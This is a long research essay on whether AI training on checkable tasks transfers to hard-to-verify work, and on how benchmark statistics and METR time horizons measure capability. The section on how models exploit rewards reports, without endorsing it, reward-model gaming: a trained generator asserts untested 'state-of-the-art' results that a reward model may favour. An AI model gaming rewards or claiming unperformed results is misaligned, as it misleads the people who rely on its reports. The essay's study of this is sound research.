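The main 2026 rerun gave more mixed results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues reused Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Of 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. Qwen's score for answering questions about a passage rose from 11.8 to 53.6, but its instruction-following score fell from 66.2 to 59.6, a loss that Huan and colleagues had not seen. Qwen got worse at using software tools, while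 Gemma got better. Gemma gained only about 2 points on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, so once again there was little improvement to transfer. Fine-tuning did worse, lowering Gemma's score on every test outside mathematics.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's choice of strategy. Suppose a training problem can be solved with algebra but not by searching through cases, and training raises the chance that the model chooses algebra from 40% to 80%. Training has then multiplied the chance of algebra by 2 and the chance of a case search by 1/3, from 60% to 20%. In their theory, they predict the model's choices on a new problem by multiplying its original chances there by these same factors, each raised to a power c that measures how closely the two problems resemble each other.

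If the model originally chose each strategy half the time, at c = 1 the ratio becomes (0.5 × 2) to (0.5 × 1/3), or 6 to 1, so the model picks algebra 86% of the time. At c = 0.5 it picks algebra 71% of the time, and at c = 0 nothing changes. The shift toward algebra helps if the new problem also needs algebra. If the problem needs a case search, the chance of choosing the right strategy falls from 50% to 14% at c = 1, even though the model is just as good at searching as before. Training can therefore produce either transfer or forgetting on similar-looking problems.

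Their data partly fit this. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.2 different strategies per question before training and 2.7 afterwards. But about 13% of its answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts at the same question before training. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or had just been rare.

### From checked answers to conversation

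Nearly all the tests so far have answer keys. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also measured the quality of open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward separately. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

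| Training | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
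| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The conversation scores measure how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. Mathematics training raised them a lot, by 45% as much as chat training did on one test and 71% as much on the other. Training on more problems with checked answers didn't seem to help further. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many, scored about the same, at 30.3 and 65.0.

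In the other direction, chat training improved mathematics and programming about as much as mathematics training did, even though it never used a correct answer. The two models score almost the same on MATH500 and HumanEval, but the chat-trained model wins twice as often on AlpacaEval. A single number based on mathematics and code would therefore be almost the same for both. R in the earlier example should be two inputs, because reinforcement learning with an answer check and reinforcement learning with a reward model raise the two abilities in different ratios.

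The effect of adding more data is relevant to Toner's guess that small, hand-made sets of examples might cover much of what automatic grading misses. The AlpacaEval score was 34.8 with 1,000 chat prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. The larger sets also came with longer training, so the extra prompts may not account for all of the increase. Mathematics and programming made most of their gains by the first 1,000 prompts.

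These results held up when Yin and colleagues doubled the size of the model and when they controlled for the length and formatting of answers. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the ranking stayed the same, but the AlpacaEval scores fell to 21.9 for chat training and 8.9 for mathematics training. Both judges were language models and the reward was a model of human preference, so the experiment measures how appealing an answer is, and an appealing answer to a difficult question can still be wrong.

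### Rubrics, judges and recorded verdicts

One way developers can reward work that has no answer key is to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for a legal memo might give three points for identifying the governing statute, two for answering the strongest objection and one for clear organisation. A grading model scores each item, and the total becomes the reward. This makes the grade easier to inspect, but the model being trained earns nothing for qualities the rubric leaves out. It can also satisfy the wording of a criterion without meeting its purpose.

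A judge model can instead compare whole responses. This suits tasks where people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to score either alone.

A third approach uses decisions that people have already made, such as which papers other researchers cited or which journals accepted them, to turn part of research judgement into a task with a known answer. Although the answer took years to arrive, a training program can check a prediction against it instantly.

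Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and date, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Each model was given only titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper whichever one was listed first, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model without this training, scored 81.6%. On papers published after the training period, training raised the Qwen model's score from 71.7% to 83.1%.

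The team used a smaller version of this judge as a reward. For each of 4,000 recent papers, a second model proposed several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Nobody carried out the ideas, but three leading language models compared them and preferred those the second model proposed after training to those it proposed before training 81.5% of the time. Training with an untrained judge produced a win rate of 73.0%, so most of the improvement over an even 50% required no citation data.

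Journal decisions are a more direct record of what editors and reviewers chose. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published papers in eight fields to short research pitches, removing the methods, results, authors and journal. Models then predicted which of four tiers each paper's journal belonged to. After fine-tuning, the best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology), compared with 25% for random guessing.

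Gong and colleagues also compared models with human judges in management research. The best model, with only 4 billion weights and 4,479 training examples, scored 59.2%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2%. Their majority vote, based on only about three ratings per pitch, scored 41.6% on the pitches where one tier won outright. The model was also trained on how journals had sorted papers, whereas the editors gave their own opinions of quality.

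On the same benchmark, Gong and colleagues gave leading models without this training a written rubric derived from experts, and the models averaged only 31.1%. The rubric did not capture much of what separates the tiers, so a reward based on it would probably have trained models poorly.

The two projects got different results with reinforcement learning. Tong and colleagues used it successfully. Gong and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored 40.3%, well below the 55% to 59% from direct fine-tuning, and they suggest that this kind of judgement is hard to put into words. Tong and colleagues had more than 100 times as many examples and an easier two-way choice, so comparing the results doesn't show which method suits judgement better.

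### Judgement or the habits of institutions

Citations and journal tiers reflect fashion, reputation and editors' preferences as well as quality. Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest shortcuts by comparing papers linked to the same academic, or papers on closely matched topics, and training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Their larger model, trained only on computer science papers, improved by 3 to 7 points in other fields. This model seems to have learned something broader than which topics or laboratories are popular.

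Training on citations also helped predict peer reviewers' scores and online attention. This is weaker support, because reviewers and readers belong to the same communities as the people who cite papers. The abstracts the model reads also usually report results, so they include evidence that the method worked, which a researcher doesn't yet have when choosing an experiment.

Gong and colleagues' pitches are closer to that situation because they leave out the results, and what models learn from them seems to transfer less well to other fields and periods. Models trained on management pitches averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer decisions. The model trained on older decisions labelled too many papers exceptional, apparently because standards had risen since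 then.

When GPT-4.1 only had to say which of two pitches had reached the higher tier, it was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. On the four-tier task, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from about chance to 55.0%. The model could already rank pitches fairly well, so much of what it learned was where management journals set the boundaries between tiers.

These projects mostly taught models to predict how a research community will respond to a piece of work. That overlaps with judgement, since communities often recognise good research. But the models could also reproduce the community's mistakes, and Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. In a takeoff model, research taste matters because it makes each experiment more productive. Testing whether a trained model provides this gain would require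 running the experiments it selects and comparing their results with those of experiments selected by other means.

### How models exploit these rewards

A reward model or judge only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, including outputs that are scored highly by mistake, as DeepSeek found with its preference-based rewards. The risk of rewarding such outputs is greater when the true outcome is years away, because nobody can quickly check whether a rising score means better work.

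Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, illustrate the difficulty of measuring improvement in research ideas. They trained a reward model to place ideas in one of five citation bands, which it did correctly 48.0% of the time, and then trained an idea generator to score highly on it. Three other language models compared the generated ideas with those of real papers. By majority vote, the share judged impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. But GPT-4.1 judged 81.8% of the trained model's ideas impactful, while GPT-5.1 judged only 19.9% impactful. All three judges preferred the trained model to the original, but they had different standards for impact.

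One published example shows how such a score might rise without better ideas. The trained model generated a proposal for a system to detect faked faces, which included the claim that it would "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", though nobody had built or tested it. Kale and colleagues had tried to remove results from the training descriptions, but if some confident claims remained in the descriptions of well-cited papers, the reward model could have learned to favour them. They do not describe the example as gaming, and a single output can't establish that it is. They trained the reward model and the generator on different papers, which makes memorised answers less useful but doesn't stop the generator from copying the style of successful papers.

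Both citation projects used separate judges for the final evaluation. This catches tricks that work on only one model, but not biases that language models share, such as a bias toward technical detail. Kale and colleagues note that their trained model's ideas were more specific and closer to an engineering plan, which may make the ideas more useful or only make them look more finished.

### Model size, training budgets and tests

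The largest model in the controlled transfer experiments, the Guru study's 32-billion-weight model, behaved much like the 7-billion-weight version. The 2026 reruns of Huan and colleagues' work used models with 12 to 14 billion weights. Leading commercial models are far more capable, and their broader pretraining might give them more latent ability in distant fields for reinforcement learning to draw out. But in Hu and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, gains inside the training field grew faster with size than gains outside it, which points the other way. These results don't justify confident extrapolation to the models that takeoff forecasts are about.

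The training runs were also small compared with that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' models made about 1.6 million attempts each. Yin and colleagues' main runs involved about 61,000 each and took around three hours on eight graphics processors. If early training teaches general habits and later training teaches narrower skills, short runs will overstate how much transfer to expect from long ones. Alternatively, very long training on many fields at once might build skills that no short run could.

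The choice of tests may matter most. Hu and colleagues tested law, medicine and finance with questions that had known answers. The other transfer studies used similar tests, so most of their evidence concerns transfer from one verifiable task to another. A model can gain nothing on a medical quiz and still become better at planning a clinical trial, or the reverse. Yin and colleagues came closest to testing hard-to-verify work, but they looked at single replies to chat requests, without extended reasoning or multi-day projects.

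## Benchmark statistics and the general factor

The training experiments used small models and short runs, while benchmark results also cover the leading commercial models. If one number is enough to measure capability, a model's scores on some benchmarks should predict its scores on the rest, and to a large extent they do. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor, explains most of the differences between models' scores. The large share it explains is the main empirical argument for measuring capability with one number.

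### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Developers rarely test every model on every benchmark, and a benchmark stops being informative once most models score near the top. The ECI deals with both problems by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

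This is an S-shaped curve. A model scores close to 0% if its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and close to 100% if its capability is far above. The slope determines how quickly scores climb in between.

Only the difference between a model's capability (C) and a benchmark's difficulty (D) matters, so the scale needs an anchor. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e^−1.6), or about 83%. GPT-5's capability is 2.65, which gives 93%. The gap looks small because the test is easy for both models. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 would score 79%.

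Ho and colleagues used a program to estimate the capabilities from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, so the average model's capability is estimated from about seven results.

The program will assign every model a capability value even if no single ability exists, so the test is how well those values predict benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude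 models scored lower.

### Evidence for a single factor

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in Epoch AI's shorter account of the same analysis), the median correlation was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

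Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could produce the correlations between benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

That 75% and Epoch AI's correlation of 0.73 reflect almost the same pattern. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the largest component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With 17 benchmarks and an r of 0.73, the share is 75%. But the two results came from different collections of scores, so their agreement is some evidence that neither is a quirk of one dataset.

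Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers inflate their models' capability estimates by concentrating on the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks whose results leading developers had published and from benchmarks those developers had never reported. Estimates from the first set were only 0.12 units higher. Frontier models gain that much in less than three months, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

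The link between this factor and effective compute dates from the pretraining years. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models that had only been pretrained. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within a family of models built by the same recipe at different sizes, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from a given amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues could also use the scores of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. In that period, a forecaster could use compute to predict general capability, and general capability to predict a specific skill, with fairly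 small errors. The data predate reasoning models, so we can't tell from them whether these predictions still work.

### Evidence for further dimensions

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, applied a related method, principal component analysis, to the data behind the ECI. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then repeats the process on the variance that remains. The first component gave positive and fairly even weights to science, coding, mathematics and reasoning tests but captured only about half the variance.

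The second component was only borderline significant, but it has a clear interpretation. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that use a computer, do office tasks or play the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of video and visual physics and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest, which explains the title. In models up to late 2025, skill at agentic work was therefore partly separate from skill at advanced mathematics. A program can check the results of both kinds of work, so the second component doesn't divide verifiable tasks from hard-to-verify ones.

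Other analyses differ on the number of dimensions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found only one such factor in 12 benchmarks run on 96 recent model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting).

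The usual rule for counting factors can miss real ones, however. Statisticians measure a component's size by its eigenvalue, where 1 is the variance of a single benchmark. They keep the component only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would normally produce. In Zhu's data, that threshold was 1.57 for the second component, whose eigenvalue was 0.91. Suppose that 12 benchmarks fall into two groups of six, with Epoch AI's correlations of 0.79 within a group and 0.68 between groups. The second eigenvalue is then 1 + 5 × 0.79 − 6 × 0.68, or 0.87, so statisticians using the rule would count only one factor even though the example was constructed with two distinct groups.

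Zhu therefore added a test of prediction. For each of four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, he predicted the models' scores from their results on the other 11, using either the plain average of those results or three separate factors. The average accounted for 77% of the variation and the three factors for 81%. This improvement was small but larger than expected by chance, and using three factors also helped with the eight academic and technical benchmarks. However, the advantage reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. A single number therefore accounts for most of the variation in these scores but misses some real structure.

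A September 2026 extension of the ECI gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. They cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four-ability version predicts scores left out of the fit better than the one-ability version does, by about 1,000 points on a standard measure, with an uncertainty of about 33.

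That is a very large margin, but it doesn't show that AI models differ from one another in four ways. The test-takers include nine tiers of people, from average adults to committees of experts. People tend to do very well on abstract puzzles and poorly on PhD-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single scale could rank both groups correctly. Part of the improvement probably comes from describing this difference between people and AI models, rather than the differences between AI models and their successors that matter for takeoff forecasts.

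The data also cover only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human tiers differently. The older question-answering tests appear as a separate ability partly because nobody has run them on recent models, so this apparent ability may reflect when the tests were run more than what they measure.

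### One underlying ability, or many improved together

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, and everything else improves with it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take different work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that are good at many things.

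AI history contains examples that resemble both narrow and general gains in capability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

We can't tell the two worlds apart from correlations between benchmark scores. Suppose five developers have budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the deep world, each budget buys a proportional amount of a single ability used in both mathematics and legal writing. In the contingent world, each developer splits its budget equally between a mathematics team and a legal team that share nothing, and each team's results are proportional to its funding. In both worlds, the five models' mathematics and legal scores have a correlation of 1. The worlds would differ only if a developer increased funding for one team but not the other.

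Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical fact that test scores correlate from the theory that a single mental capacity causes the correlation. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations arise if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Overlapping training data could similarly produce correlations between language models' benchmark scores.

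Burnham sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, since broad transfer would make much of that spending unnecessary. But developers might buy the data even if training does transfer broadly. The training experiments described earlier are better evidence than either, because they changed one kind of training at a time. They showed some transfer, often weak between distant fields, which suggests a world somewhere between the contingent one and one with broad transfer.

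If one number can measure AI capability only because of how developers spend their money, it would stop working for any ability they neglected or did not know how to train.

Burnham suggests testing the explanations with an unusual benchmark that models have never trained for. If the deep explanation is right, scores on it should follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the choice of benchmark.

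Haznitrama and colleagues give a small example of what such a test might find. They adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as expected if there is a general factor. But scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and difficulty processing images may explain the result better than poor reasoning, since the models did worse with images in all three tests. Still, a general factor found in one set of benchmarks may not extend to a different kind of test.

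### Models from different years

Comparing models released years apart makes any two abilities that improve over time look related. Suppose developers improve two unrelated skills by 10 points a year each. Among models released on the same day, the skills vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the skills is then about 0.89 for models spread evenly over five years, 0.25 for models spread evenly over one year, and zero for models released on the same day.

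Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend partly on the range of models compared. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

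One remedy is to subtract the trend by fitting a line through each benchmark's scores against release date and keeping only how far each model lies above or below it. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found a drop from 74.5% to 59.6% in the share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, but with only 96 configurations, the uncertainty around that drop was wide enough to include no drop. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor, but models that are good for their date on one benchmark still tend to be good for their date on others.

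What remains after this adjustment may still not be a single ability. Developers release large and small models at the same time, and the large ones are usually better at everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied open models of known size and concluded that the dominant factor largely reflected model size. A statistical model that separated size from capability predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' scaling-law method. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

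The first factor's share also depends on how an analyst counts models. Zhu's main analysis treats the same model at two reasoning settings as two entries. Merging these entries raised the share from 74.5% to 90.2%, a bigger change than adjusting for date produced. Forecasters should be cautious about reading much into the exact percentage in any of these studies.

A cleaner remedy is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer divided the models into periods and analysed two mathematics benchmarks, one programming benchmark and one general knowledge benchmark in each.

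| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |
| All periods together | 22 | 93% |

(The last row also includes three models from before March 2023.)

Reasoning training would produce this decline if it raised some abilities more than others, and pooling the periods hides the decline completely. But the last period has only four models. Four models with unrelated scores on four tests would give the first component about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points can't spread out in many directions. The best models were also near the maximum score on several of the tests by then, so the remaining differences between them were partly noise. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

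### What the benchmarks leave out

A statistical analysis can find only the abilities that the benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues list the scoring method for 39 benchmarks, and nearly all of them count correct answers or completed tasks. Just one, a test of creative writing, uses a rubric. In another, models write long research reports, but the score used in the index is citation accuracy, which reflects little of a report's quality. The benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself must also be easy to run.

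This selection limits what the index can measure. Suppose a model gains a full unit of capability on 38 equally weighted benchmarks and nothing on the writing test. Its index rises by about 0.97 rather than 1, so a forecaster looking at the total would see almost no sign that its writing hadn't improved. In practice, the lack of improvement often affects the index even less, because a model with only seven scores may never have taken the writing test.

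The speed of progress on the index needs the same caution. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Extrapolating the trend in September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, would have underestimated the following year's scores. The acceleration could be general or confined mostly to checkable work, and an index made almost entirely of checkable tests would rise at much the same rate in either case.

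Sparse data exclude more of the hard-to-verify work from the analysis. An analyst needs scores from many models on the same benchmarks, so tests with few results tend to be left out. In the leaderboard that Zhu used, 513 of 548 configurations had a score on a set of PhD-level science questions, but only 117 had one on GDPval, a newer benchmark of professional tasks that compares pairs of outputs for quality. GDPval was the only one of Zhu's 12 benchmarks to use comparative judgements.

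Factor analysis has another limitation, which adding a few benchmarks would not fix. The ADeLe Team, a research group that develops a different way of evaluating models, points out that factor analysis finds only abilities on which the tested models differ. If every current model were equally bad, or equally good, at choosing research directions, that ability would explain none of the differences in their scores, and the analysis would miss it. The ability could become a factor later, once some models had improved and others had not.

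The team instead chooses 18 abilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each a question demands. Comparing a model's ability profile with these demands predicts fairly well which questions it will get right, even on unfamiliar tasks. The list does not change when new models appear, which is an advantage over the ECI. But someone still has to decide whether each answer was right, so the method doesn't solve the problem of measuring work that is hard to verify.

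*AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six areas of creativity and found one factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. Models that are good at one kind of creative task therefore tend to be good at the others. The same pattern would appear whether creativity depended on the same ability as mathematics or on a separate ability that varied independently between models. Distinguishing between these explanations requires analyzing creative and mathematical scores together.

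### A direct test of verifiable and hard-to-verify work

Such an analysis would start with models released within a few months of one another and several benchmarks of each kind. The two kinds should require similar amounts of invention and take people similar lengths of time. The analyst would fit one capability number per model and examine the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If hard-to-verify work depends on a separate ability, models that score above their prediction on one hard-to-verify benchmark should tend to do so on the others. Repeating the analysis for models from before and after reasoning training arrived would show whether the separation had grown.

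Removing the general factor from a set of benchmark scores can make the remaining correlations negative even without specialisation. If the factor is a nearly equal-weighted total, each model's residuals must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its prediction on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this gives an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer removed such a factor from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average.

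The pattern among the residuals is more informative than their average. The residuals for competition mathematics and PhD-level science correlated at +0.59, and those for school arithmetic and programming at +0.53, while most correlations between the two pairs were strongly negative. This seems to separate hard reasoning from routine execution. A program can grade all four tests, so the extra dimension again lies within verifiable work.

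Zhu's study comes closest to the analysis needed, because it adjusts for release date and predicts benchmarks that were left out. But it groups the benchmarks as economic or academic, and its only judged benchmark, GDPval, can't form a factor of its own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, GDPval shared one with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks checked by a program. The four-ability version of the ECI likewise groups the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects judged by people, with automatically tested software work.

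These two cases are a mild argument against separate tracks for verifiable and hard-to-verify work. They suggest that current benchmarks divide mainly between long tasks that involve tools and short question-and-answer tasks. But the estimates are imprecise, and both judged benchmarks test finished work done to a client's brief. Neither tests whether a model can decide which problem is worth working on, so they provide little evidence about research judgement.

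Nobody appears to have published an analysis that compares models from the same period and groups the residuals by how easily people can verify the work. Epoch AI has begun to report separate ECI scores for software engineering and mathematics, but both fields are largely verifiable. A score for hard-to-verify work would need several judged benchmarks with results for the same few dozen recent models.

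## Performance on real work, by how easily it can be checked

Measuring how well models do hard-to-verify work requires tasks from actual jobs and people to grade at least some of the results. A few such tests now exist, and they could reveal two different problems with using a single number for capability. Models may lag on hard-to-verify work by a constant amount, which a forecaster could measure once and subtract from every prediction. Or they may be improving more slowly at that work, so the lag grows and last year's correction is already too small.

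### Time horizons in different fields

METR's original time horizons came only from software and research tasks. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to other fields, mostly with data from existing benchmarks.

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success on a task from how long the task would take a person. On METR's software tasks, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. A model with a horizon of one hour therefore succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. For the many benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed the same slope and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

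| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

Computer use differs from software mainly in the length of its time horizon, which is 50 times shorter. That puts it 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. If both horizons keep growing at the same rate, a forecaster can predict the computer-use horizon by dividing the software horizon by 50.

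The self-driving horizon grows more slowly than the mathematics horizon. Over 20 months, a mathematics horizon that doubles every three months grows about 100-fold, while the self-driving figure only doubles. A forecaster who assumed the starting ratio between them would hold would overestimate self-driving about 50-fold by the end. One number could still predict both, but only if self-driving kept gaining one doubling for every six or seven in mathematics.

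These differences have little to do with verifiability. A program can check the computer-use tasks too, and on one of the two benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its designers examined. Self-driving depends on different hardware and data from language models, so its slow growth is weak evidence of how language models will do at legal advice or research planning. METR said it did not know whether performance on benchmarks differs from performance on real tasks by a constant factor or in its rate of growth. It also suspected that designers choose benchmarks in fields where progress is likely soon, which would leave out the slow fields.

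### METR's latest measurements

The software trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Even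 so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Ratings like these show that models improved, but not whether they improved by more or less than the tenfold rise in software.

The software figures also have weaknesses. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In the January 2026 version of its task collection, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

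The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, but a constant error in level would not affect a forecaster's comparison of growth rates. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

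Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also require different gains in ability at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In 2025 the computer-use horizon was around two minutes. If the difficulty of computer-use tasks also barely rises over a similar range, that horizon could increase sharply with only a small gain in ability, and a forecaster would mistake this for catching up.

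### The same software tasks under two kinds of grading

In August 2025 METR compared automatic and human grading of the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests these developers had written.

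The agent passed all the tests on 38% of its attempts (±19 points). METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and found that none produced code the project could accept without substantial further work.

| Problem found in review | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
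| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

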